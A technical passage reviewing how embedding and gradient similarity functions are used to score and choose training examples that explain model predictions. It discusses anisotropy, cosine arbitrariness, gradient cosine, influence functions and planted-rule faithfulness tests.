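Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured how closely embeddings crowd together in 19 encoders. Crowding was worst in GPT-2, an early language model, where random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. One of its 768 dimensions held 41% of the variance, and a dimension that large dominates the dot product. With these embeddings, every explainer would score about 0.99 or more, even one that picked its examples at random. Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs would spread the scores out, but it would not correct their order, which is also poor. Across the nine most crowded encoders, cosine similarity had an average rank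 correlation of 0.32 with the correct answers, compared with 0.60 across the ten well-spread ones.

Parupudi then compared cosine with 18 other similarity functions. On the well-spread encoders, none beat cosine by a useful margin. On the crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of the two vectors' entries raised the correlation by about 0.05, because ranking ignores how much larger the one giant entry is than the rest. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions changed little. Removing the top ten slightly hurt cosine on the well-spread encoders, because those directions carry real information there.

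So the embedding is worth checking before use. Parupudi's test measures the share of the total variance in the largest dimension, with 1% as the dividing line. An encoder's training is a less reliable guide. E5-Mistral is crowded although its developers trained it to be compared by cosine, and multilingual BERT is well spread without such training.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A subtler problem arises when training doesn't determine the angles between a model's embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) reports this problem in recommender systems that use the dot product of a user vector and an item vector to predict how much the user will like the item.

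Suppose, for example, that two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film's vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user's vector by 3, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same, and so does every recommendation. But the films' vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Rescaling the second entries instead would give −0.8.

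Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training linear models of this kind leaves the choice between such rescalings open, so the cosine similarities are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permissible rescaling makes each item similar only to itself. Another common training method, which penalises large entries in the user and item vectors separately, does give unique cosines. The proof covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep networks have similar or larger problems.

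Bouhsine accepts the proof but attributes the problem to how the model is trained. If the model scales every item vector to length 1 during training, as many modern encoders do, including CLIP and sentence encoders, then rescaling one dimension would generally break that constraint, so the dimensions can no longer be stretched arbitrarily. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't fix the problem, because the stretching has already affected their directions.

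Building a model for cosine similarity is a good defence against the charge that the measure is arbitrary, but the scale of the scores can still make them a poor measure of likeness. E5 and E5-Mistral were both built for cosine similarity, yet a cosine of 0.8 under E5 says little about how alike two texts are, and E5-Mistral's embeddings are crowded together.

### The model's own embedding or an independent one

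A neural network computes an embedding of each input as it makes a prediction, usually in the layer before the output. Researchers can compare inputs using these embeddings or those from a separate encoder.

The main reason to use the model's own embedding is that it reflects what the model has learned. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. Its embedding may put two photographs with rulers close together, even if the moles look nothing alike. An independent encoder could easily miss this connection and give a low score to the example that would expose the fault.

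The drawback is that the embedding contains the model's mistakes, so the score in the same example would be high even though a patient would see no resemblance. The embedding also differs from model to model, which makes it unsuitable for comparing explanations of two models. And it favours explainers that use the same embedding to pick their examples.

There is a mathematical objection as well. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the recommender argument to the hidden layers of neural networks. If h is the embedding and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix D

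(W D⁻¹)(D h) = W h

so D h serves the network just as well as h. Cain applied such changes to a small network for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR-10 images. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarities changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the images. In both cases the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which means that about one or two of the ten neighbours were replaced.

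The experiment proves that the model's predictions alone cannot determine which set of similarities is correct. It does not prove that the embeddings that training produces are bad measures of similarity, because Cain inserted the changes by hand. Whitening is one way to get a single set of similarities. It rescales the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the cosines the same for any D. However, it gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones.

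An independent encoder avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers can use it to judge every model and explainer by the same standard, and can check it against human judgement first. But a general-purpose encoder may represent moles or satellite images poorly, and its similarity scores don't reflect what the model relied on.

It therefore seems best to compute the score in both the model's embedding and an independent one, and to report the two scores separately, since an average would hide any disagreement between them. If an example is close only in the model's embedding, the model may be using a feature that people overlook or would reject, like the ruler. If it is close only in the independent embedding, it looks like a good precedent, but the model represents the two cases differently.

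### Checking similarity functions against people

People find it hard to put a consistent number on how similar two images are, so most tests ask them for comparisons instead. In a two-alternative forced choice, a person sees a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate more similar to the reference. A similarity function passes the trial if it scores that candidate higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

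Two benchmarks of this kind are in wide use. BAPPS, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes as containing about 484,000 human judgements, mostly asks which of two distorted versions of a small image patch is closer to the original. NIGHTS, which Fu and colleagues built for DreamSim, uses whole generated images that share a subject but differ in things like pose, layout and colour. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, added a third test with about a million judgements, in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. They also trained TPIPS, which compares images on whatever aspect the user names, and tested it alongside older functions:

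| Function | BAPPS (chance 50%) | NIGHTS (chance 50%) | Odd one out, overall (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL embedding | 65.2% | 87.9% | 60.1% |
| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

Each specialised function ranks first on the dataset made for training it, so the columns should not count equally. BAPPS is the least informative for relevance scores, because training examples are not distorted copies of the explanandum. Fu and colleagues built NIGHTS from 100,000 sets of images, keeping about 20,000 on which at least six people had voted unanimously. DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS therefore shows that it gets clear cases right, but is little evidence of how it handles close ones.

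Agreement was lower when Wang and colleagues asked about particular aspects, such as lighting or an animal's pose. DreamSim, which can't take the question into account, matched a randomly chosen rater 50.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in that test, reached 58.4%, and the best version of TPIPS reached 64.7%. Two human raters agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. A function like TPIPS could make a relevance score more exact by comparing, for example, the shape of moles and ignoring the lighting. But it doesn't separate aspects perfectly. When asked to compare the number of objects, it gave pairs of ducks a higher similarity to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

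Good text encoders also rank close cases differently. In Tacheny's study, any two of the six encoders put between 8% and 15% of comparisons in opposite orders. If two explainers have nearly the same score, the choice of encoder may determine which one scores higher.

Tests of order do not show whether the values themselves are right. *CLPIPS* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient, which treats the function and a person as two raters and accounts for absolute agreement as well as correlation. This is closer to what is needed to average the values. The paper also notes that image similarity functions still fall short of matching human judgements for particular users or tasks.

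A similarity function that works on everyday photographs can fail on other kinds of data. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) cites a study by Wolters and colleagues, who collected 11,524 human comparisons of satellite images. SSIM and a standard pixel-based measure matched the human judgments barely more often than chance, and Wolters and colleagues used the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings instead.

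For unusual data, such as heart traces or molecules, it would be safer to run a small test on the data at hand. An expert could look at 100 explananda, each with two training examples, and pick the closer example from each pair. If a similarity function agrees with the expert 80 times, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. A test of this size is large enough to rule out a function that is no better than guessing, but too small to choose between two good ones.

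## Do similarity measures pick sensible examples?

A similarity function that agrees with people on which of two photographs looks closer to a third may still be a poor way to choose explanations, because an explanation also has to suit the model and its prediction. Hanawa and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of ranking functions, which explainers use to order training examples. They tested 14 and recommended gradient cosine, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the input being explained and a training example.

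Nine of the 14 similarity measures compare inputs or activations by applying Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product to the raw input, the last hidden layer, or all hidden layers joined together. The other five use gradients: influence functions, relative influence, the gradient dot product, gradient cosine and the Fisher kernel. The Fisher kernel resembles influence functions but replaces the Hessian with another matrix.

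### Three minimal tests

Faithfulness and plausibility are hard to measure directly, so Hanawa and colleagues instead use three tests as minimum requirements. A ranking function must pass all three to be suitable for explaining by similar examples, but it may still be poor even if it does.

The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised in 2018 for heatmaps, checks whether explanations are faithful to the model. For each prediction to be explained, the ranking function ranks the training examples twice, once using the trained model and once using a copy with random parameters. The correlation between the two rankings should be close to 0. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the examples can't reflect how the model works.

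The identical class test checks whether explanations are plausible. The top-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicted, so an explainer fails if it explains the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog. The score is the share of explained predictions that pass.

In the identical subclass test, experimenters randomly split the original classes into two groups, A and B, and train a model only to tell A from B. Suppose cats and ships both fall in A. To pass, the top-ranked example for a photograph of a cat must be another cat, even though a ship has the same label. The test counts only cases that the model classifies correctly, because an example can't match both a wrong prediction and the true subclass.

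Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), questions (TREC), news articles (AG News), and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They trained logistic regression and at least one neural network on each. For every combination they repeated the procedure 10 times, training on a random subset of the data and drawing 500 test cases. These are the average results for six of the functions:

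| Ranking function | Randomisation test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Raw-input cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Cosine similarity on raw inputs was bound to fail the randomisation test because it doesn't use the model. The pass mark was rather generous, since last-layer cosine passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on Segment.

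On the class test, a random pick would score about 0.10 with ten classes and 0.25 with four. Influence functions did no better than this with the neural networks for MNIST (0.09) and AG News (0.24). Their average is higher mainly because they did well with some of the logistic regressions.

Gradient cosine has the best average scores, but it was not best in every case. On MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study, it scored 0.54 on the subclass test, while the cosine across all hidden layers scored 0.71. The all-layer cosine is classed as failing the randomisation test because its correlations were high on other datasets. Its correlation on MobileNetV2 was only 0.02, so it may well be the better choice for that network.

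Most explanations contain several examples, and Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether all of the top ten came from the right subclass. With gradient cosine, they all did in 86% of cases on the MNIST network, but in 6% on MobileNetV2 and 1% on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. This is a strict test, but it means that a user who sees ten examples for a photograph will usually find some from another subclass.

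### Why dot products fail

Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. The explanandum's length is the same in every comparison, so only the training example's length and its cosine with the explanandum affect the ranking. If the explanandum has length 1, an example with cosine 0.1 and length 10 scores 1.0, while an example with cosine 0.9 and length 1 scores 0.9. The first example is almost at a right angle to the explanandum and ranks higher only because it is longer.

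Hanawa and colleagues found that in the CIFAR-10 network, influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product picked only the very few training examples with extremely long vectors, often to explain predictions for inputs of quite different classes.

Influence functions belong in that list because influence is also a dot product. Assume that the Hessian H in the influence formula is positive definite, so that it has an inverse square root. If g(z) is again the gradient at example z, and a(z) = H^(−1/2) g(z), then

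influence = g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) = a(t) · a(z)

relative influence = a(t) · a(z) / (‖a(t)‖ ‖a(z)‖)

So influence is the dot product of the transformed gradients. For this version of relative influence, Barshan and colleagues divide influence by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which equals ‖a(z)‖, rather than by the size of the parameter shift. Dividing by ‖a(t)‖ as well gives the cosine of the transformed gradients and leaves the order of the examples unchanged.

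Barshan and colleagues measured the effect of removing the length by using influence functions and relative influence to find the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different examples in total, while relative influence, which removes the length, returned 26,430.

However, length can't be the only problem. Switching from influence to relative influence raised the class test score from 0.09 to 0.82 on the MNIST network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Gradient cosine, which omits the Hessian, scored 0.99 on that second network. The Hessian, or errors in computing with it, may have distorted the angles on the CIFAR-10 network.

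### Why gradient cosine picks the right class

For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues derive a formula that explains why gradient cosine succeeds. Let x be an input and p the model's class probabilities. The residual r is p minus a vector that has 1 at the example's label and 0 elsewhere. For the input being explained, the label is the model's prediction.

Ignoring the intercept, the loss gradient for the weights of class c is r_c x. For a second example with residual r′ and input x′, the dot product of the two full gradients is

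Σ (r_c x) · (r′_c x′) = (r · r′)(x · x′)

where the sum runs over the classes. The gradients have lengths ‖r‖‖x‖ and ‖r′‖‖x′‖. Dividing by both gives

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The gradient cosine of two examples in logistic regression is the cosine of their residuals multiplied by the cosine of their inputs.

The first factor favours examples of the same class. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so an example's residual can be negative only at the position of its label. If two examples have the same label, their residuals have matching signs in every position and the cosine cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the signs are opposite in two positions, which often makes the cosine negative.

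Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for ship. It predicts "cat", so the residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Two training examples compare with it as follows:

| | Training cat | Training dog |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Residual | −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.4, 0.1 |
| Cosine of residuals | 0.96 | −0.72 |
| Cosine of inputs (assumed) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
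| Gradient cosine | 0.48 | −0.65 |

The dog has the more similar picture, but the cat ranks first.

The formula also implies that badly fitted examples tend to have longer gradients. In a two-class model, an example whose label has a probability of 0.99 has the residual (−0.01, 0.01). If the label has a probability of 0.01, the residual is (−0.99, 0.99), which is 99 times as long. A dot product therefore strongly favours badly fitted examples, including mislabelled ones.

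The formula is simpler still with two classes, as in the subclass test. Every residual then has the form (−a, a) or (a, −a), so the cosine of two residuals is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. When the inputs are word counts, which are never negative, an example with the other label can't rank above one with the predicted label, and the input cosine alone orders the examples with the predicted label. Gradient cosine is then equivalent to a raw-input search over only the training examples with the predicted label.

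This accounts for its lead over raw-input cosine on the two logistic regressions for text, where it scored 0.72 against 0.53 on AG News and 0.87 against 0.81 on TREC. For these models, the gradient adds only the label to what the inputs already provide.

In deep networks, the formula holds for the weights of the final layer, with the last hidden activations in place of the inputs, but the other layers contribute their own terms. On the CIFAR-10 network, Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine separated same-class pairs from different-class pairs. But used alone, it scored about chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must carry the information about subclasses.

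### How much the tests prove

Gradient cosine has an advantage in the class test because it uses labels and last-layer cosine does not. If last-layer cosine searched only the training examples with the predicted label, this advantage would disappear, and last-layer cosine would score a perfect 1.000 by construction.

An explainer that picked a random training example with the predicted label would also pass the class test. It would pass the randomisation test too, since two random orders are nearly uncorrelated. It would fail only the subclass test, scoring about 0.20 if each group had five equally common subclasses. The subclass scores are therefore more informative, and gradient cosine has a smaller lead on them.

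By design, the class and subclass tests also favor examples of the same class. An explainer that shows a dog to explain why the photograph is not of a dog would fail both, though contrasting examples can be useful. Hanawa and colleagues limit their claims to explanations that offer similar examples as support, so this is not a mistake in the study. But the tests are a poor way to compare explainers with different aims, since an influential example, for instance, may come from any class.

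*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software toolkit for evaluating methods that trace predictions to training data, including the class and subclass tests. The documentation page *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* lists predicting the model's decision from its top examples under "downstream tasks" and the randomisation test under "heuristics". It reserves "ground truth" for measures that retrain the model on different data and compare the actual changes with the estimated ones. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests methods for image generators by removing the top-ranked 2% of training examples for each generated image, retraining the generator, and measuring how much the image changes when the new generator starts from the same random noise.

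The subclass test also assumes that the model has separate mechanisms for the subclasses, as Bareeva and colleagues point out. If a model treats cats and ships alike, a faithful explainer may be right to show a ship for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues checked this assumption by plotting the hidden activations. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AG News. Some of the low scores on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect the model rather than the ranking function.

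Hanawa and colleagues also didn't ask users whether the failing explanations were implausible. They rely on a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and argue that an explanation from the wrong subclass looks like a mistake. A dog offered as evidence for "cat" surely would, but a frog offered as evidence that a cat is an animal might not. Hanawa and colleagues grant that some users would accept the frog, but answer that a designer can't count on every user to group animals in the same way.

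### What later studies found

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) repeated the class and subclass tests on 4,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, and divided the score by the length of the training example's gradient, which ranks the training examples in the same order as cosine similarity. On MNIST, this measure scored 0.979 and 0.975 on the two tests, while influence functions scored 0.107 and 0.096, about what guessing would give.

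The order reversed when the task was to find mislabelled training examples. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, influence functions scored 0.991 and the gradient function 0.030. Removing length helps find typical examples of the right class, but it discards the information that identifies labelling errors.

Whether influence functions fail also depends on the set-up. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than in the MNIST experiment, they scored 0.835 on the class test, close to the 0.868 of an approximate version of the gradient function. Yolcu and colleagues computed influence from the final layer only, and suspect that influence functions did poorly on MNIST because that network's final layer had too few parameters.

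The case for gradient cosine has held up reasonably well for image classifiers, and researchers still use it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which looks for the parts of a training image that affected a prediction, uses gradient cosine because it did best on the three tests.

The results are different for language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the class test on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One task was to name which of five emotions a sentence expressed. For Llama 2, the top-ranked training example had the right emotion 88.5% of the time when ranked by hidden-state similarity, compared with 26.7% for the gradient dot product and at best 33.2% for influence functions. On a task with ten kinds of grammatical change, hidden states scored 100% and the gradient dot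 product 14%. All the methods did well on arithmetic problems.

Li and colleagues did not test gradient cosine, so vector length might explain their low gradient scores. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a language model's outputs to its training data, does include it. These are its scores for finding unsafe training examples in the simpler of two settings:

| Model | Hidden-state similarity | Gradient cosine | Gradient dot product |
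|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.672 | 0.584 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.686 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.371 |

The cosine beat the dot product for every model, as expected from the argument about length. But hidden-state similarity beat both, and it takes much less compute. The ranking was the same in the harder setting.

An encoder can also do well on the class test without access to the model being explained, which casts doubt on the test as evidence of faithfulness. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the test to fine-tuned language models, using labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". On the safety labels, a small off-the-shelf text encoder did better than both a gradient-based method and the paper's own method.

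Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, suggest a reason why gradients perform weakly in language models. They took questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, a structured data format. This let them change the task and the format independently.

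To compare two datasets, they averaged the gradient cosine over all pairs of examples and corrected for noise by dividing by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, a raw average of 0.08 between datasets with within-dataset averages of 0.25 and 0.16 becomes 0.08/0.20 = 0.40. The corrected cosine was about 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same type of answer format, and about 0 for datasets with the same questions but different types of format. This pattern held across eight models from four families.

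The logistic regression formula makes this less surprising. Gradient cosine is higher for examples whose outputs call for similar corrections, and a language model's output is the text of an answer, not a subject label. Shared answer words can't fully explain the result, though, because Kim and colleagues left out the gradients of the layers that convert words to vectors and back. They also tested only question answering. They acknowledge that training data in the right format often improves benchmark results, so an example that shares only a format may have affected the answer. But most people would be puzzled to see a mathematics question with the same four letters given as the explanation for a model's answer to a history question.

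The choice between gradients and embeddings matters more than small differences in test scores suggest, because two ranking functions could do equally well on a class test and still show a user quite different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. They found that the rankings from gradients and from separate text encoders were almost uncorrelated across the training data.

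## What do existing explainers score, and why do outliers matter?

Explainers that rank training examples so differently should also differ in how closely their examples resemble the explanandum. Nematov and colleagues measured this resemblance for influence functions, relative influence, datamodels and TracIn. Relative influence had by far the highest relevance score, but on a second dataset it was the worst at finding the training examples from which the model had learned a planted rule. Nematov and colleagues attribute both results to class outliers, which are training examples with high loss because they are mislabelled or ambiguous between classes.

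### Relevance scores for dogs and fish

Nematov and colleagues used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For the classifier, they took InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, and replaced its output layer with new layers that learned to tell dogs from fish. Each explainer returned 2, 5 or 10 training images per explanandum. The similarity function was the cosine between embeddings from a pretrained model. These are the relevance scores:

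| Explainer | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| TracIn | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Relative influence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Relative influence scores at least 0.15 higher than the other three explainers at every list length, although the images later in its list are less similar. If its list of ten contains its list of five, images six to ten have an average similarity of (10 × 0.68 − 5 × 0.76)/5 = 0.60, which is still higher than any score of the other three explainers.

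The same calculation for TracIn gives its sixth to tenth images an average similarity of (10 × 0.27 − 5 × 0.55)/5 = −0.01, when even the images from influence functions average 0.5. The paper also describes the three lower-scoring explainers as having similar scores, which doesn't fit 0.27. That figure is probably a misprint or a miscalculation, and it seems safest to ignore it.

Without a random-pair baseline or a nearest-neighbour maximum, it's hard to say how good 0.74 is. Relative influence reached 0.76 with five images, so the maximum for two must be at least that high. Relative influence therefore fell at least slightly short of the maximum for two, but the gap could be much larger.

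The paper doesn't name the model behind the embeddings either. If it was InceptionV3, relative influence may have had an advantage, because it compares the directions of gradients, and the gradients of the first new layer are built from InceptionV3's features.

The paper also doesn't give error bars or the number of explananda. If the standard error were 0.02, relative influence would still be clearly ahead, but the order of the other three would be uncertain. Ideally, the error bars would also include variation between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that random starting parameters and random batches can produce different models from the same data, and that traditional methods don't properly account for this. An image that is an outlier for one dog-and-fish classifier may be less of an outlier for another trained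 on the same data.

### Why the same images keep coming back

A user who asks about ten different photographs and sees the same two training images each time will learn little about any of them. Nematov and colleagues call the ability to give different explanations for different cases distinguishability, and measure it in three ways:

- The popularity of a training example is the probability that it appears in the explanation of a random explanandum.
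- The active domain is the number of different training examples that the explainer ever uses, which one can divide by the size of the training set.
- The overlap is the expected Jaccard overlap between the explanations of two random explananda.

Suppose an explainer gives three cases the explanations {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Example a has a popularity of 1 and the others have 1/3 each. The active domain contains four examples, and any two explanations have an overlap of 1/3.

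On the dog and fish images, the results for 2, 5 and 10 examples were:

| Explainer | Active domain, as printed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.095, 0.059, 0.040 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Datamodels | 0.21, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 |
| TracIn | 0.017, 0.017, 0.018 | 0.31, 0.56, 0.40 |
| Relative influence | 0.366, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 |

An overlap of 0.40 between two lists of ten means they share about six images. The lists share about three for influence functions and about one for relative influence.

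The active domain figures can't match their definition. Every image in a top-two list is also in the top-five list, so the number of different images can't fall as lists get longer, but the figures fall in three of the four rows. One possible explanation is that the number of different images was divided by the number of places to fill, which is the number of explananda times the length of the list. Relative influence would then have used 0.73, 1.1 and 1.5 different images per explanandum. These numbers rise with list length, as they should.

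Counts from Barshan and colleagues show the same pattern. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, influence functions returned 4,869 different images in lists of five and 2,279 in lists of one. These counts are 0.10 of the 50,000 places and 0.23 of the 10,000 places. If this is what happened, the ranking of the explainers is still correct at each length, but the figures for different lengths are not comparable.

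When Nematov and colleagues plotted popularity against loss, the images that recurred most under influence functions, datamodels and TracIn usually had high loss. The two most popular images for each of these explainers are hard even for a person to classify. But the highest losses in the plots are only about 0.05. If this is the usual log loss, the model gives even these images' labels a probability of about 0.95, so they are hard for the model only compared with the rest of the training set.

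Barshan and colleagues found more extreme cases in their logistic regression for handwritten digits. The training example that influence functions ranked as most helpful had an average probability of only 0.17 for its own label, compared with about 0.93 for the example that relative influence ranked highest.

For influence functions and TracIn, the main cause is the large gradients of badly fitted examples. Datamodels use no gradients, so this cannot be the only cause. An unusual example may really affect many predictions, because leaving it out of training moves the boundary between the classes.

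Barshan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier in two dimensions. Influence functions rank a single outlier as the most influential example for every input in a large region, and five other high-loss examples cover the remaining inputs. Under relative influence, the outlier's region shrinks and 65 other examples cover the rest.

But repetition doesn't fully explain the low relevance scores. With two images, datamodels had an overlap of 0.04, close to the 0.02 of relative influence, but a relevance score of 0.55, close to the 0.50 of influence functions. Many of the images datamodels selected were therefore specific to the case but still didn't resemble it much. Those images may have affected the prediction, or the estimated weights may have been noisy.

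No later study seems to have repeated the whole comparison, but there is some further evidence of recurring outliers. In their paper on AIDE, Nematov and colleagues paired each of 100 text messages with its ten most similar and ten least similar messages, and checked whether similar messages received similar explanations. TracIn gave the same explanation even to dissimilar messages. Influence functions and datamodels did not clearly separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones, while relative influence did better. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows the ten top-ranked training images for one test image, and those from influence functions again look atypical, though this is only an illustration.

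### Testing explainers with planted rules

To test faithfulness, Nematov and colleagues needed predictions whose causes they knew. They took a collection of 5,574 text messages and changed it so that the labels followed three artificial rules, each with exceptions. The AIDE paper gives the numbers:

- French messages are spam. The original data contained none, so they added 110, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as not spam.
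- Messages of under 30 characters that contain a question mark are spam. None of the 197 such messages had been spam, and afterwards nearly four fifths were.
- Messages with four digits in a row are not spam. Of 512 such messages, 504 had been spam, and afterwards 398 were not.

They then trained a classifier made up of the pretrained language model BERT and two added layers. On new messages that met the rules' conditions, it was right 83%, 85% and 92% of the time, so it had learned the rules reasonably well.

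If the model flags a French message, a faithful explanation should include other French messages. Those labelled as spam follow the rule and should support the prediction. Those labelled as not spam break it and should count against the prediction. For a rule with condition c, the correctness of an explainer is

Cor(c) = 𝔼ₜ [ (number of examples in E(t) that meet c) / |E(t)| ]

where the average covers only explananda that meet c. Correctness is thus the average share of an explanation's examples to which the rule applies, whether they follow it or break it.

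| Explainer | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| TracIn | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Relative influence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The AIDE paper reports results separately for each rule. For French messages, influence functions scored 0.93 on followers and 0.91 on breakers, while relative influence scored 0.59 and 0.25. Relative influence scored lower on the other two rules, with 0.22 and 0.31 on followers and 0.10 and 0.15 on breakers. These seem to be the scores for five examples, because averaging over the three rules gives 0.80 for influence functions and 0.27 for relative influence.

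Nematov and colleagues attribute the failure to loss. Suppose the model can't tell which French messages are the exceptions. It then does best by giving every French message a 0.8 probability of being spam. This prediction is off by 0.2 for a follower and 0.8 for a breaker, so the breaker's gradient is about four times as long as that of a similar follower. Influence functions give higher scores to examples with longer gradients, and relative influence removes this effect.

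They go further and describe relative influence as excluding examples with high loss. The formula doesn't support this. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, report that for a model with a single output, relative influence does not depend on the training labels. One can see roughly why from the gradient, which is then r(z)v(z), where r(z) is the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1) and v(z) is the gradient of the output itself. Relative influence becomes

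g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) / ‖H⁻¹ g(z)‖ = ± g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ v(z) / ‖H⁻¹ v(z)‖

The size of r(z) cancels, and the label determines only whether the example counts for or against the prediction. The same cancellation happens in any two-class model, including the spam filter. A badly fitted message loses its extra weight but isn't penalized, and its rank among the other messages depends only on the direction of its gradient.

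This makes the low scores for rule-breakers harder to explain, because a French message labelled as not spam should point in much the same direction as the other French messages. Perhaps ordinary personal messages, nearly all labelled as not spam, point in a closer direction and fill the list of opposing examples first.

Relative influence scored low, but still four to six times as high as chance. French messages make up about 2% of the data, and the other two rules apply to about 4% and 9%, so an explainer that picked messages at random would have an average correctness of about 0.05.

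### The evidence for a trade-off

Nematov and colleagues conclude that suppressing outliers makes explanations more relevant but can make the explainer less faithful. They measured relevance on images and correctness on text, so the experiment does not show both effects on any one task. This is easy to miss because a single table headed "image classification" contains both sets of results.

On the text messages, relevance and correctness might well have risen together. A French message that breaks the rule has a high loss, but it also resembles a French explanandum, at least in an embedding that reflects which language a message is in. Influence functions found far more French messages than relative influence did, so they might also have scored higher on relevance.

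For the same reason, high correctness does not prove faithfulness. A nearest-neighbour search with a multilingual encoder would probably return French messages for a French explanandum without using the spam filter at all. Nematov and colleagues did not include such a search in the comparison.

The design of the test also matters. About a fifth of the messages under each rule break it, which keeps the losses high and favours explainers that give extra weight to high loss. Tailor and colleagues planted a rule without exceptions and got a very different result. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels, using a different pattern for each original class. The trained network then misclassified nearly every test image that carried the pattern. For each of 100 such test images, they counted how many of the 50 training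 images responsible appeared in an explainer's top 50:

| Ranking function | Share found |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of last-layer features | 0.985 |
| Influence functions (approximate) | 0.058 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 |
| Random choice | 0.011 |

A likely reason is that the network had fitted the patterned images almost perfectly, so their loss gradients were small. Tailor and colleagues did not test relative influence, so their experiment can't establish how faithful it is. But it shows that a plain similarity search can find the true causes when influence functions miss them. This search used the network's own features, and an independent encoder might have missed a nine-pixel pattern.

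### Whether to suppress outliers

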